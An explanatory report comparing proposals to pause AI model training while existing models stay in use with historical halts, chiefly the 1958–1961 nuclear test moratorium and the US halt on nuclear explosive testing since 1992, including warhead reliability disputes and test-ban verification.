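# Precedents for freezing technology development while existing systems stay in use

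## What it means to stop development but keep using what exists

Some proposals for slowing artificial intelligence (AI) would stop companies from training stronger models but let people keep using the ones they already have. Office workers could still draft letters with a chatbot and programmers could still use it to fix bugs, but they would not get a more capable model until the halt ended. Whether this could work is a practical question, and people have faced versions of it with other technologies. Governments stopped test explosions of nuclear weapons but kept the weapons, and navies stopped building battleships but kept many of their existing ones in service. Biologists have stopped whole lines of experiments, once by agreement among themselves and once because the US government stopped funding them.

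In this report, a development halt is a rule or agreement that stops a defined step in making a technology more capable, for a set time or indefinitely. Continued use is the operation of systems that already existed when the halt began. A halt usually covers something narrow, such as an explosion, a class of ship or a computation above a certain size, and allows related work to continue. What people can keep doing depends largely on how narrowly the halted step is defined.

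### Three kinds of halt

In a voluntary moratorium, the scientists, companies or governments doing the work promise to stop. The halt can begin within days because it requires no new law, but anyone who made the promise can withdraw it. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes how several AI developers might organise such a halt. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and training, and other developers pause related work once they hear of the result. They resume only after reaching set safety thresholds.

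When a government or foundation stops funding development, the work remains legal. Those who depended on that money have to stop, but a laboratory with another backer can continue.

A legal or treaty ban forbids further development outright. A national law binds people and companies in one country, while a treaty binds the states that join it, which then have to control their own companies. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants such a ban for AI, through a treaty for all members of the United Nations and an international agency that would have to approve any large training run in advance.

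Whether a halt is voluntary or ordered by government has consequences apart from whether the halt is wise. *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a 2023 commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, accepted that companies may set their own pace but opposed a government order. According to the commentary, no US federal or state body had clear legal authority to impose one, and opponents would go to court at once. They would argue, among other things, that the First Amendment, which protects the receipt of information, also protects the use of lawfully gathered data to train a model. No court had tested that argument. A voluntary pause avoids the legal problem, but a company that stops alone may fall behind competitors that continue.

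Any kind of halt can include exemptions, which allow work that the halt would otherwise stop. Exemptions are either written into the rules or granted case by case. When more than one party has agreed to stop, they also need verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping to the halt.

### Training, reinforcement learning and inference

The model behind a chatbot consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets or changes the weights. Early in a language model's training, the software typically feeds in a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely next time. After this process is repeated across an enormous body of text, the model can write fluently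 on most subjects. Specialists call this stage pretraining, which the University of Michigan's *AI Literacy Glossary* defines as initial training on large, general datasets.

A spam filter is a more familiar example of training. An email company runs a program over messages that people have marked as junk and adjusts the program's numbers until it can identify junk by itself. Large AI models are trained on a vastly larger scale. Training is often the part of building a model that needs the most computing power, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress.

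Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well. The score can come from people. When chatbot users mark one answer as good and another as bad, the developer can use those reactions to make answers like the good one more likely. Scoring can also be automatic. For example, a model tries to repair a piece of software, a test shows whether the repair works, and the developer strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts.

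Inference is running a trained model to get answers or actions, without changing its weights. Someone who asks a chatbot what to cook with leftover rice is using inference. The chatbot's weights stay the same throughout the conversation, though it may seem to learn because it takes account of earlier messages. If the developer later uses the saved conversation to adjust the weights, that is training.

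The line between developing a model and using it is less clear inside a laboratory than at home. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, because the model has to make its attempts before anyone can score them. A developer can still stop reinforcement learning and inference separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the company paused some reinforcement learning and, as a separate step, some inference on its research computers.

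### The training-only pause and the letter of March 2023

A training-only pause halts the training of stronger AI models but leaves existing models available to users. The first widely known call for one was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023).

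In its letter, the institute asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had just released. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, and research was to shift towards making existing systems more accurate, secure and trustworthy.

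Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not cover all AI research or the use of systems already on the market. People could keep asking ChatGPT for recipes, and companies could keep selling software built on GPT-4. The large computation needed to produce GPT-4's successor would have to wait.

Drawing that line requires a measure of "more powerful", which the letter did not give. The institute later suggested using the total amount of computation in a training run. PauseAI's October 2024 proposal would cover any general-purpose model that has more than 10¹² parameters (the learned numbers, which include the weights), used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, or was expected by its makers to surpass GPT-4. A fixed line becomes outdated as models improve. Models well beyond GPT-4 are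 now in everyday use, so a pause that began today with the 2023 line would forbid training models weaker than those people already have.

Any line between development and use will leave some work hard to classify. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular job such as reviewing legal documents, counts as training because it changes the model's weights. But it usually needs little computation, so a threshold based on computation would normally allow it. Brookings also asked whether a moratorium would cover only the training of large systems, or also research that might make it possible to build a powerful system with less training. The letter's call for more "accurate" systems is near this boundary too, since a more accurate model is for many purposes a more capable one.

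Other proposals also restrict use. PauseAI would have its international agency approve deployments as well as training runs, so its plan is broader than a training-only pause. David Manheim, who took part in a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, reported afterward that a fair number wanted to return to the state of AI before GPT-4, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog survey of the arguments. That would have meant withdrawing a model already in service. A restriction can also apply directly to use. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off two of its newest models for all customers after a White House directive against their use by foreign nationals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Customers lost systems they had begun to rely on, which a training-only pause is meant to avoid.

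No major laboratory paused in response to the letter. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead". A year after the letter, the institute's executive director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and had if anything sped up. The first pauses that leading laboratories disclosed came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic stopped some training for a matter of weeks (Fortune, 2026).

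The six-month version had few defenders even among people who feared AI. Astral Codex Ten reported that the organisers of the 2023 debate could not find anyone to argue for it, although many participants had signed the letter. Critics objected that companies would probably need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so they could observe the pause without stopping anything. They also argued that chips would keep improving during the pause, and that developers could then make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made in steps. Finally, they expected the most careful companies to obey and the least careful to gain on them. The one benefit was more time to learn how to control AI systems and to prepare laws and institutions for them. Much of the argument since has been over how long a pause should last, when it should start and who should enforce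 it.

### Five questions for each case

Earlier halts can inform that argument only if one asks the same things of each. Five questions cover most of what matters for a training-only pause:

1. What exactly was stopped?
2. What stayed in use?
3. What upkeep did the old systems need?
4. Where did money and effort go instead?
5. How did the halt end?

Upkeep is the work needed to keep an existing system safe and usable without the halted activity. A city that stops building bridges still has to inspect, paint and repair the ones it has. That is easy enough while the city can hire skilled workers. But if welders learn their trade mainly by building new bridges, a long halt will leave the city short of people who can repair the old ones. The third question is therefore partly whether upkeep depended on the halted activity. This question applies directly to AI, because developers repair some faults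 in a model by training it further.

Displacement occurs when money and effort move from the halted activity to permitted ones that also raise capability. If a town forbids new houses, for example, builders can add storeys to the old ones and dig out their basements, so the town's floor space keeps growing although everyone obeys the rule. In the 2023 debate over pausing AI, Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, predicted that laboratories would build models with fewer parameters than the rule forbade and use them more efficiently. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, also warns that new methods for running models could drastically change what existing ones can do, and suggests restricting the publication of such methods.

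The last question is included because a halt may not end on its stated date. Brookings expected that as a six-month moratorium ran out, some people would demand an extension, others its removal and others a new set of rules, and that the uncertainty would make it hard for companies to plan hiring and research. While some thought six months too short, Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, worried that a pause could last too long. He pointed to temporary moratoria that had become permanent. The end of a halt can also depend on a condition instead of a date. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

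The cases differ enormously in how much was in use when the halt began, which affects how comparable they are. When the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, it had thousands of warheads in service that it had to keep in working order. When biologists stopped certain recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, the technique was so new that there was almost nothing outside the laboratory to keep running. Such a case is useful for studying how researchers agree on a halt and lift it, but it offers little evidence about upkeep or the interests of users.

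The institute that published the 2023 letter listed four examples of technologies on which society had already "hit pause": human cloning, changes to the human germline (the genes that people pass on to their children), gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a virus more dangerous) and eugenics. These are harder to compare with AI than they look, because none was a commercial product with many daily users. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by January 2023, two months before the letter, according to Murray (2023).

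## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

From early November 1958 until the end of August 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded no nuclear weapons. They had no treaty or agreed inspections, and any of them could have resumed testing. All three kept their existing weapons, and the United States also kept putting new designs into service, including some it had altered after it stopped testing.

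### What a test explosion was for

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, measured as the weight of ordinary high explosive that would release as much. A kiloton is a thousand tons and a megaton a million. Thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, work in two stages. In the first, called the primary, high explosive crushes a core of plutonium or uranium until its atoms split in a chain reaction, and the energy from this explosion sets off the second stage. From 1955 US designers tested "boosted" primaries, which also contained small amounts of the hydrogen isotopes deuterium and tritium. These fused and released many neutrons, which split many more of the plutonium or uranium atoms. Boosting made primaries much smaller and lighter, which mattered because the United States wanted warheads that missiles could carry.

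Governments exploded nuclear devices for many reasons. *Reasons for Nuclear Testing* (Fetter, 1992) lists demonstrating a nuclear capability, trying out new designs, maintaining confidence in stockpiled weapons, giving weapon scientists practice, improving safety, studying how explosions affect military equipment, and building canals. A development test showed whether a new design worked. According to the *Nuclear Weapons Databook* (1987), a proof test might confirm a weapon's yield around the time it entered service, and laboratories occasionally exploded a finished warhead from the stockpile.

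Each nuclear weapon design went through few tests. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) puts the usual number at fewer than ten over a weapon's development and service life. Miller, Brown and Alonso all worked at Livermore, one of the two US laboratories that designed nuclear warheads (the other was Los Alamos).

The laboratories also used tests to find out whether an accident could cause a nuclear explosion. In most early bombs, designers had kept some or all of the nuclear material apart from the high explosive, so an accidental detonation could not start a chain reaction. Boosted primaries made that difficult. Designers therefore wanted a fully assembled weapon that would produce no significant nuclear yield if its explosive went off at any single point, a property they called one-point safety. They could not predict this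 reliably with the computers of the time, so the laboratories had to set off the explosive and measure the result. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) reports that more than a third of the 29 tests of boosted designs in Los Alamos's 1955, 1956 and 1957 series were safety tests.

### How three governments stopped

On 22 August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower announced that the United States was ready to begin talks on a test ban on 31 October. It would suspend its own tests for one year from that date and might then extend the suspension a year at a time. A week later the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to the date for talks but not to a moratorium. The Soviet Union had not tested since March. According to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle 1985), a history published by the US Department of Energy, it resumed testing on 20 September and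 continued until 3 November. Britain also stopped testing and joined the talks in Geneva. The moratorium thus consisted of separate national decisions that overlapped from early November.

Each government had suspended only its nuclear tests. None had promised to stop designing warheads, making them or preparing in case tests resumed. When Eisenhower extended the US suspension in December 1959, he said the country would continue its "active program of weapon research, development and laboratory-type experiments".

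France had made no promise to stop testing. It exploded its first nuclear device in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and tested three more by April 1961. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept to the moratorium for another year and a half after the first French test.

Without inspectors, each side had to rely largely on its own instruments to detect cheating by the other. Underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes, and Ogle records that by mid-1960 part of the effort to keep the Nevada Test Site ready had shifted to research on seismic detection. People and equipment previously used for testing were now being used for verification.

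### New weapons without new tests

Miller and colleagues count 18 weapon designs in the US stockpile in 1958. By the end of the moratorium, the military had retired one and added seven, for a total of 24. Some of the added designs relied on earlier tests. In 1956, the United States had finished the tests for its first thermonuclear weapons with boosted primaries, the Mk 27 warhead and the B28 bomb, and both were ready for deployment when the moratorium began.

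The laboratories knew of few problems at that point, partly because weapons had been leaving service quickly. By 1958 the United States had retired 11 designs at an average age of less than four and a half years, before many faults had time to appear. Weapons stayed in service longer after that, and the newer ones were more complicated. After inspections, and after testing resumed in late 1961, scientists concluded that four of the 24 designs had problems that only further nuclear tests could resolve. Of ten new designs deployed by 1964, half developed such problems.

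### Experiments at the edge of the halt

Los Alamos designers found the first serious problem without a nuclear explosion. They used the halt to re-examine puzzling results from their last safety tests with better methods of calculation. In June 1959 two of them, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported that a weapon's behaviour in an accident seemed to depend critically on where in the explosive the detonation began. A design that had passed its safety test might fail if the explosive went off at a different point. The finding cast doubt on the safety of four weapon systems that had become operational in 1958. The military restricted their handling, and the manufacturers halted some production. Miller and colleagues write that the B28 was in effect grounded, and that the air force put some bomber missions in Europe on hold at a time of high international tension.

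In August 1959 Los Alamos proposed a series of experiments it called hydronuclear. The experimenters would build a primary with far too little plutonium or uranium for a nuclear explosion and set off its high explosive at one point. The first shot would use too little of this material for any nuclear reaction. They would add a little more each time until they detected a reaction, and stop below an agreed limit on the energy released. From the trend they could work out how the complete weapon would behave if its explosive were accidentally set off at one point.

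Eisenhower approved the experiments on the understanding that none would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. Officials in Washington told Los Alamos that such work was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium. The first experiment was on 12 January 1960, and eight more followed within a month, at depths of 50 to 100 feet. Los Alamos carried out 35 in all, and Livermore a smaller number in Nevada. The largest release in the early series was equivalent to about a thousandth of a pound of high explosive. The largest in the whole Los Alamos programme, in June 1961, was equivalent to four-tenths of a pound, roughly one five-millionth of a one-kiloton explosion.

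Whether these experiments broke the halt depends on the definition of a nuclear explosion, and no government had officially adopted one. Thorn and Westervelt suggest counting an experiment as a nuclear explosion only if the nuclear material releases at least as much energy, gram for gram, as high explosive. By that measure none of the experiments qualified, and Herbert Scoville, a well-known opponent of testing, later agreed that they were not bomb tests. But the US government had settled the question by itself and in secret. Other countries could not have observed the experiments, and they went almost unnoticed outside Los Alamos until Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, mentioned them in a memoir in 1976. The zero-yield standard that the United States later adopted, which allows no self-sustaining chain reaction, would have prohibited a few of them.

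The experiments could show that a primary was unsafe and point to a safer design, but not what yield the safer design would give, because boosting begins only after considerable fission has occurred. For the first weapon studied, apparently the B28, Los Alamos happened to have fully tested a safer version before the halt, so it could refit the weapons already in service. When a B-52 bomber crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966, high explosive detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that the refit had cut the risk of a sizeable nuclear blast in that crash by a factor of more than a thousand. Another weapon, which had not yet gone into production, had no tested alternative, and its deployment had to wait until well after the moratorium.

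### The W52 and the W47

In 1959 the W52, the warhead for the army's Sergeant missile, was nearly ready for production when two accidental explosions at Los Alamos killed six people. The explosions happened because a type of high explosive, also used in the W52's primary, was more sensitive than expected. Los Alamos replaced it in the warhead with a safer, somewhat less energetic one. Because of the moratorium, the designers could check the change only with computer calculations and hydrodynamic tests, in which they detonated the explosive without setting off a nuclear explosion.

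Los Alamos was confident enough in the W52 warhead that it did not test it immediately when nuclear testing resumed in 1961. The warhead entered the stockpile in April 1962. When the laboratory later tested one, it produced only a fraction of its expected yield, too little for the army's purposes. Los Alamos redesigned the warhead and successfully tested the new version within three months of the failure.

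Los Alamos had to change the explosive without a nuclear test because of the moratorium, but the moratorium does not fully explain why the army received a defective warhead. By April 1962, the United States had been testing again for about seven months, and the laboratory could have tested the W52 first. If the halt had continued, the same confidence might have kept the weapon in service indefinitely. Miller and colleagues say that even in 1987, with much better computers, experienced designers would not have changed a warhead's high explosive without a nuclear test.

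Livermore's W47, the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, had a different fault. Its designers had not managed to make the primary one-point safe before the moratorium, which then prevented the tests they needed to develop a better one. Instead, they fitted a mechanical safety device that was supposed to prevent a nuclear yield in an accident and move out of the way when the crew armed the weapon. Other US weapons had used such devices successfully, and the designers had no particular reason to expect trouble.

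Corrosion eventually stopped the mechanism from completing its movement. Inspection alone revealed the fault in many of the sampled warheads, which implied that a large fraction of the W47s would not explode, and that fraction was growing as the warheads aged. Livermore could not find a workable repair, so it replaced the whole primary with one known to be one-point safe. It needed a nuclear test to certify the new combination.

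The moratorium also kept designers from discovering a fault in weapons that were otherwise largely sound. They knew how fast the radioactive material decayed but had underestimated how much the decay would reduce a boosted weapon's performance. After testing resumed, an aged W45, which Livermore had developed partly during the moratorium, and an aged B43 bomb each produced half the expected yield. The same concern applied to seven designs or families of designs. The laboratories used further tests to develop new maintenance procedures. Miller and colleagues argue that if the moratorium had continued, crews might have followed the old procedures and kept weapons beyond their useful lives.

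### Rosengren against Kidder

Two decades later, these cases became evidence in the debate over a popular movement's call for the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals. In his 1983 study *Some Little-Publicized Difficulties with a Nuclear Freeze*, Jack Rosengren argued from past warhead faults that a ban on underground tests would severely undercut the United States' ability to keep its weapons reliable. Opponents of a test ban cited the study frequently, according to the *Evaluation of the 1983 Rosengren report*, a critique by the Livermore physicist Ray Kidder.

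Kidder disputed Rosengren's reading of the cases in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, his reply to Rosengren's defence of the study. He argued that the W45, W47 and W52 had entered service without adequate testing, so their failures revealed little about thoroughly tested weapons. He also maintained that nobody had needed a nuclear test to find or correct the problems with the W56, W58 and W68. He said the government should identify and deal with any weapons still in the stockpile that had not been thoroughly tested.

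On this view, the mistake between 1958 and 1961 was to stop testing while still changing designs and deploying the changed weapons. A government could avoid this mistake by keeping to designs it had already proved.

Members of Congress asked Livermore to let Kidder study the question further, and the laboratory had Miller and his colleagues prepare a separate report. The two reports appeared in October 1987 and reached opposite conclusions. Miller and his colleagues replied that no weapon is ever "thoroughly tested", because a laboratory cannot afford to test it at every temperature, age and storage condition. Experts had considered each of the faulty weapons adequately tested when it entered service. By their count, a third of the designs deployed since 1958 had later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems, and nuclear testing had revealed the problem in three-quarters of those cases.

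The W68, a later submarine warhead, shows how the two sides could draw different conclusions from the same facts. Its explosive was decomposing, so Livermore rebuilt the warheads with a more stable one that it had tried during the original development. A nuclear test of a rebuilt warhead gave an acceptable yield, but it was lower than the designers had predicted, and they never found out why. Kidder could fairly say that the repair had worked and would have done so without the test, while Miller and his colleagues could fairly say that without the test nobody would have known how much performance the warhead had lost. Miller's group used the result to persuade the navy not to relax its maintenance schedule.

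Their example of the W80, a cruise missile warhead, supports their case less than they suggest. In a low-temperature nuclear test just before deployment, the primary produced only a small fraction of its expected yield, a problem that non-nuclear tests had not revealed. This is good evidence against relying on non-nuclear tests for a new design, but the nuclear test also found the problem before deployment, as Kidder wanted such tests to do.

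In his October 1987 report, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, Kidder reviewed 14 designs that critics of a ban had cited and concluded that the designs' history had little if any relevance to the 1987 stockpile. He also asked for a funded programme to prepare for a ban, including a secure supply of the materials needed to rebuild warheads. Miller and his colleagues conceded that the laboratories had solved the ageing problem and that another fault affecting so many designs was much less likely. They were more worried about losing expertise, and argued that once the people with test experience had retired, nobody left would be able to judge whether a small change in a warhead mattered.

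Miller and his colleagues have the stronger argument about the stockpile of 1961. A permanent halt then would have preserved serious defects that nobody knew about, some of which had little to do with haste. Kidder's case is much stronger for the older and better-understood designs of 1987, and the halt that began in 1992 tested it in practice.

### The return to testing

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out 45 explosions in 65 days, 14 of them larger than a megaton. The largest, on 30 October, remains the most powerful human-made explosion. Most sources now put its yield at about 50 megatons, though the former Livermore director John S. Foster Jr. gives 63 in his foreword to Ogle's history.

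President John F. Kennedy ordered the US laboratories to prepare to test as well. They exploded a device underground in Nevada in mid-September and began a large series in the Pacific the following April. The United States conducted 98 tests in 1962, more than in any other year. The *Nuclear Weapons Databook* attributes that number to an expected ban on tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963. The laboratories were therefore testing ahead of the ban as well as responding to Moscow.

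Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of preparing to test while its diplomats were still negotiating, and Foster wrote that the Soviet programme showed every sign of deliberate preparation. The Soviet Union could hardly have carried out 45 explosions in just over two months without making many of the devices and organising the crews beforehand. A single US test in the mid-1980s took one to two years to prepare, but those tests were heavily instrumented and underground, whereas the Soviet series was mostly in the atmosphere.

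The speed alone does not show when Soviet leaders decided to resume. They might have planned from early on to break the halt, or they might have kept a test series ready as insurance and decided to use it only in the summer of 1961. The evidence for the first, harsher interpretation comes from US officials and weapon scientists, who inferred Soviet intentions largely from the tests themselves and had a stake in the conclusion. The official who suggested Ogle's history led a US programme to keep the country ready to test, and Foster presented the book as a warning to later governments.

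The moratorium covered only explosions, so preparing to test did not breach it, and the United States prepared too. Late in 1959 its planners were working on a 90-day readiness standard for the Nevada Test Site. But it had also dismantled most of its testing infrastructure, in both Nevada and the Pacific. Thorn and Westervelt report that when Los Alamos needed a team for the hydronuclear experiments, less than a year into the halt, much of its testing expertise had already dispersed to other work. Assembling that team restored some of the skills that the laboratory used in Nevada in 1961. The military task force that had run the earlier Pacific tests had disbanded, and the United States took almost eight months after the Soviet resumption to begin testing there again.

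## The halt to nuclear explosive testing since 1992

The 1963 treaty moved American, Soviet and British tests underground, where they continued for almost three more decades. The Soviet Union was the next to stop testing, and did so twice. Its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declared a moratorium from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and extended it through 1986 while the United States went on testing. Pressure from the Soviet military then forced him to allow tests again, according to *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) by Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who took part in some of the later American decisions.

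Local protest had a more lasting effect. In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from an underground test at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and public anger forced the site to close. The Soviet Union tested only once more, on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya in October 1990. A year later Gorbachev announced a second moratorium, lasting 12 months. Boris Yeltsin extended it for Russia and asked the United States to join.

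### The law of 1992

American campaigners had been trying to stop US tests since Gorbachev's first moratorium. They collected more than a million signatures in three months, and thousands protested at the Nevada Test Site (Cortright, 2025, *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban*). In 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for tests above one kiloton. It passed similar measures in the next two years, but the Senate rejected them all.

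In 1992 the House approved a one-year moratorium on nuclear testing. To win over the Senate, Mark Hatfield, a liberal Republican, and George Mitchell, the Democratic majority leader, recruited James Exon, a more hawkish Democrat. Their version shortened the initial stop to nine months but added a permanent end to testing after 1996, and it passed by 68 votes to 26. President George H. W. Bush threatened a veto, but the sponsors had attached the measure to a spending bill that included money for Texas, his home state, and he signed it on 2 October. The last US test, named Divider, had taken place 1,400 feet beneath the Nevada desert the month before.

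The Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell law included generous exemptions. After the nine-month moratorium, the United States could carry out up to 15 tests before 30 September 1996, three of them jointly with Britain, which had no test site of its own. A safety test had to involve adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead, and a reliability test required the president to certify to Congress that it was vital to national security. After September 1996 the United States could test only if another country did. India and Pakistan met that condition in 1998, so the US halt has since rested on presidential policy.

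### The price of the laboratories' consent

In the spring of 1993 officials asked Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, to approve all 15 tests: six for Livermore, six for Los Alamos and three for Britain. O'Leary, a lawyer and former electricity executive with no background in nuclear weapons, asked to hear the arguments first. At the resulting meeting, George Miller presented Livermore's proposed tests, and Ray Kidder, by then retired, came at von Hippel's suggestion to question them. Miller and Kidder had been opponents in the 1987 dispute over stockpile reliability.

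Kidder and von Hippel doubted that the tests met the law's conditions. The only new safety feature the laboratories proposed was a less sensitive high explosive for submarine missile warheads. The navy had already refused it because it would make the warheads heavier and shorten the missiles' range. The laboratories also did not seem to have specific doubts about the reliability of any weapon. The Stanford physicist Sidney Drell favoured testing because he thought the government would need the laboratory directors' support when it asked the Senate to approve a test-ban treaty.

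O'Leary was not convinced that the tests were necessary. Von Hippel recalls that the director of Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the warheads' electronics, then told her in effect that the laboratories could accept her view if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing. This is the recollection of one participant who opposed the tests, but the budget is consistent with it. The White House enforced a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons programme and gave the laboratories great freedom in spending it. Weapons spending, which had been falling since the end of the Cold War, began to rise in 1995. By 2019 it was well above Cold War levels, although the number of operational warheads had fallen by about 80 per cent. Von Hippel attributes only part of that growth to stockpile stewardship, the upkeep programme that replaced testing.

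The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the tests. President Bill Clinton sided with O'Leary and extended the moratorium on 3 July 1993. He acknowledged that more tests could improve the weapons somewhat, but said they would lead other countries to resume testing and would weaken efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He warned that if another country broke the moratorium, he would order preparations for US tests.

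China carried out eight tests between October 1993 and July 1996, and France carried out six in 1995 and 1996, but the United States, Russia and Britain did not respond with tests of their own. Von Hippel, who had just joined the White House science office, had argued against responding to China. A US test would have led Russia and Britain to resume testing shortly before a 1995 conference on the future of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The members extended that treaty indefinitely, partly because of a commitment to finish negotiating a test ban in 1996.

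There remained the question of how small an explosion a permanent ban should allow. Some officials in the Pentagon and the laboratories wanted room for small nuclear tests. On 11 August 1995 Clinton instead chose zero yield, which rules out any self-sustaining chain reaction. He made US participation in a treaty subject to six safeguards:

1. a stockpile stewardship programme to maintain confidence in the weapons
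2. modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
3. a basic ability to resume testing
4. research into better ways of monitoring a ban
5. continued intelligence on other countries' nuclear programmes
6. a willingness to withdraw from the treaty if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify, with high confidence, a type of weapon they considered critical to deterrence.

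The sixth safeguard was particularly important to the military because it meant that accepting the treaty did not commit the country to keeping a critical weapon that might not work. The president would decide whether to resume testing in consultation with Congress, with advice from the laboratory directors and the commander of the nuclear forces, among others. The people who maintained the weapons would therefore also be the first to report that maintenance had failed. That gave the laboratories considerable influence over the halt, but it also made their assurances more persuasive, because they had a recognised way to ask for a test.

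The US nuclear weapons laboratory directors have not asked for an explosive test. According to Goodman and Mallin, two former US nuclear policy officials, the directors have certified every year since 1996 that stockpile stewardship is meeting its objectives, most recently in September 2025, before Trump's order to test. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, notes that no US official has argued for new tests on technical grounds.

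### A treaty that never took effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and Clinton and 65 other national leaders signed it that day. It bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose, but does not define "nuclear explosion". It can take effect only when 44 named states, which had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the negotiations, have ratified it. This rule ensured that the treaty, once in force, would cover every country likely to matter, but it also allowed any of the 44 to keep it from taking effect.

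Eight of the states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) before it can enter into force have never done so. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which raised the number of missing ratifications to nine. Support elsewhere is close to universal. The treaty has 188 signatures, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and 179 ratifications, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

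The US Senate voted on the treaty in October 1999. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority, and the treaty got less than half the votes. Fifty of the 54 Republicans opposed it. They doubted that the laboratories could keep the warheads reliable without tests, that the United States could detect cheating, and that the ban would do much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Some expected the United States to comply while other countries did not. The doubt about reliability was reasonable at the time, since stockpile stewardship was only a few years old and many of its main machines were unfinished.

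Political tactics mattered as well. Senator Jon Kyl had secretly gathered promises to vote against the treaty, and the Republican leader, Trent Lott, kept the hearings and debate too short for supporters to rally public support. The National Academy of Sciences later reviewed the technical objections and concluded that the ban's benefits in limiting new weapons far outweighed anything a country might gain from secret tests at very low yields.

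The moratorium continued because it did not depend on the Senate. Later presidents kept to it without asking for another vote, and a future president could also end it without one.

### What the sensors can detect

The treaty's monitoring system has operated provisionally for years. Cortright counts 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. More than half of the stations are seismic. They record ground vibrations, and analysts locate the source by comparing when the vibrations reach different stations. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the two usually produce different mixtures of waves. Other stations detect sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air. A fourth group samples the air for radioactive particles and gases, which provide the best evidence that an explosion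 was nuclear, because a large chemical blast can produce much the same seismic signal.

Small nuclear tests can be hard to detect and identify. Their seismic waves may be too weak to reach enough stations, and even when instruments record them, the signals may have too little detail to distinguish an explosion from a small earthquake or a mining blast. Seismic events of this size are also far more common than large ones. A small underground test may not release the radioactive gas that would confirm it was nuclear.

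A country can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber, a technique called decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, the device is packed against the rock, so the shock crushes the rock and sends out strong waves. In a chamber, the hot gas expands first and presses on the walls much more gently. When the United States tried this in 1966, in a cavity about 34 metres across in a Mississippi salt dome, the seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been without the cavity. At that ratio, a 700-ton explosion could look like a 10-ton one. A country that cheated this way would have to dig the chamber without being detected by satellite and keep the radioactive gas inside, which becomes harder as the explosion gets larger.

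If the treaty were in force, a member that saw a suspicious signal could request an inspection of the site. Without that option, governments have to argue over data collected from a distance, and very small nuclear experiments may leave no useful data. The Hoover Institution says that experiments above the zero-yield limit might release as little energy as two kilograms of TNT, and no distant seismometer could show whether a blast of that size included a nuclear reaction. The limit governments adopted is therefore well below anything they could check from outside.

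They also disagree over whether everyone accepted it. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the test ban treaty, says all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty understand the test ban treaty to prohibit any self-sustaining chain reaction. But Russia and China have never said what counts as a test under their national moratoria, which are the promises that currently apply.

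### The dispute over resuming tests

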